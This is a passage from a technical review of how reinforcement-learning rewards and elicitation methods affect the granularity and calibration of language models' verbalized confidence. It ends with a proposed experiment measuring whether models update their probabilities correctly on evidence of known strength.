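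Other versions use a different scoring rule or derive it differently. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) and *LoVeC* (2025) both use a logarithmic score. LoVeC trains models to rate individual statements in longer texts with whole numbers from 0 to 10, so its ratings are coarse by design. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-type reward by averaging over users with different tolerances for error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the best permitted report is the one just above or just below the true probability.

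Models still round their probabilities with these methods. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) examined the confidence of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 math problems after several kinds of training. A model rewarded only for accuracy wrote just four different values. The model trained with the Brier reward was less overconfident but still wrote only values with one decimal place, such as 0.8 and 0.9. Models trained with variants of that reward occasionally also wrote 0.85 or 0.95.

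In the biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues, the Brier-trained model also made updates of nearly the right size, although the models that wrote out their probabilities used few distinct values. A model can thus learn to update better without learning to write much finer numbers.

### Paying the model to use more numbers

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also tried to reduce rounding directly. One of their rewards pays a model for using parts of the scale that it has neglected, and another pays it for writing unusual values:

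uniqueness reward = 1 − 2 × (share of answers within one point of this confidence)

They combined these with a reward for putting answers on the correct side of a cutoff. For each of seven tolerated error rates from 0% to 25%, they pooled 384 recent answers and found the cutoff that accepted the most answers without exceeding that rate. They rewarded right answers above the cutoff and wrong answers below it, and penalized the reverse.

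The resulting model used a much wider range of values, although it still favored round ones. The share of questions it could answer with at most 5% errors, averaged over three sets of math problems, rose from 0.8% under the Brier reward to 42.4%. That comparison exaggerates the gain because a model that relies on a few values has very few confidence cutoffs for choosing which questions to answer. AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, also rose, from 0.678 to 0.837.

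Most of the improvement came from the reward based on cutoffs rather than from the variety of numbers. Without the cutoff reward, the model could answer 16.3% of the questions with an error rate of at most 5%, but its error rate averaged over all cutoffs was 19.3%, the same as under the Brier reward alone. On general-knowledge questions, which differed from the training questions, removing the uniqueness reward lowered the average error rate from 37.7% to 33.5%.

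Such rewards can distort research on updating, because a model rewarded for unusual numbers may write 91 before the evidence and 93 after it even if its belief hasn't changed. The trained confidence also isn't necessarily a probability. Even after Rodriguez and Rohrbach corrected the scale, the ECE on math was 0.125, compared with 0.087 for the model with the Brier reward. A researcher would have to convert the numbers into probabilities before comparing an update with Bayes' rule.

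Training can also improve a finer reading without pushing the model to write more varied numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested an extra stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The extra stage raised the AUROC of the average over first digits from 0.836 to 0.877 on tasks like those in training, and lowered that average's Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar tasks.

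### Access, accuracy and evidence on updates

The methods differ in what they require from a user and in how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | What it requires | Does the finer report predict correctness better? | Evidence on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit or whole-number weighting | Token probabilities | Slightly, in Qwen3-32B | Coin tosses, without a comparison with written numbers |
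| Averaging repeated answers | Several calls | Yes in some models, no in others | Forecasts and social pressure, with evidence of unknown strength |
| Distribution over answers | One longer reply | Usually, but not in mathematics | None in the work above |
| Pairwise comparison | Many calls and a set of other questions | Better than direct ratings in all five models | None in the work above |
| Training with a scoring rule | The ability to train the model | Yes, though the models still round | Biology experiments |

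The gaps in the last column matter even for methods that predict correctness well, because a good score on single reports doesn't show that a method detects updates.

### A comparison on evidence of known strength

A direct comparison could use problems with exact answers. Suppose nine bags in ten are type A and the rest are type B, and someone picks a bag at random and draws a red ball from it. If 60% of the balls in type A bags are red and 50% in type B bags, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the probability that the bag is type A should rise from 90% to 91.5%. Researchers could change the percentages of red balls to set ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4, which should raise the probability from 90% to 93.1%, 94.7% and 97.3%. They could also vary the prior and include evidence that lowers the probability.

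Some problems should have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, with the same share of red balls in both types of bag. The draw then gives no evidence about the type, so any change in the reported probability comes from noise or the extra text. A second set of problems should use natural evidence, because a reasoning model can solve the bag problems by arithmetic. The biology experiments would work here, since we can use their known outcomes to measure the average strength of the evidence.

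An open model with a single token for each whole number would let researchers test every method on the same problems. They would collect the prior and posterior in separate calls and give each method the same token budget. They would also compare the original model with copies trained on unrelated questions. For closed reasoning models, they could still compare repeated answers, distributions and pairwise choices.

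For each method, they could then fit

change in log-odds = a + b × ln(likelihood ratio)

A slope b of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. The method's sensitivity also depends on its noise s, the standard deviation of the changes when the likelihood ratio is 1:

sensitivity = b × ln(likelihood ratio) / s

Suppose one method has a slope of 1 and noise of 0.5, and another has a slope of 0.5 and noise of 0.1. For a likelihood ratio of 1.2, their sensitivities are 0.36 and 0.91. Updates measured with the second method are half their proper size, but their average reaches twice its standard error after only about five repetitions, compared with about 30 for the first. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to treat reports of 0 or 100, for example as 0.5 and 99.5.

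The cases where the written number stays the same matter most. To test averaging fairly, researchers should identify these cases with one set of calls and calculate the averages from another. Otherwise, they would select cases where chance had hidden a change and then include those same chance results in the averages.

If a finer reading changes in the right direction in these cases but does not change when the likelihood ratio is 1, rounding has hidden real updates. If it does not change in either, the model may not have updated on the evidence, or the method may be too insensitive to detect the update. Testing with stronger evidence would help separate these explanations. If the method clearly detects a response to a ratio of 4, and its noise is low enough to detect a response to a ratio of 1.2, it should also show any response the model makes to the weaker evidence.
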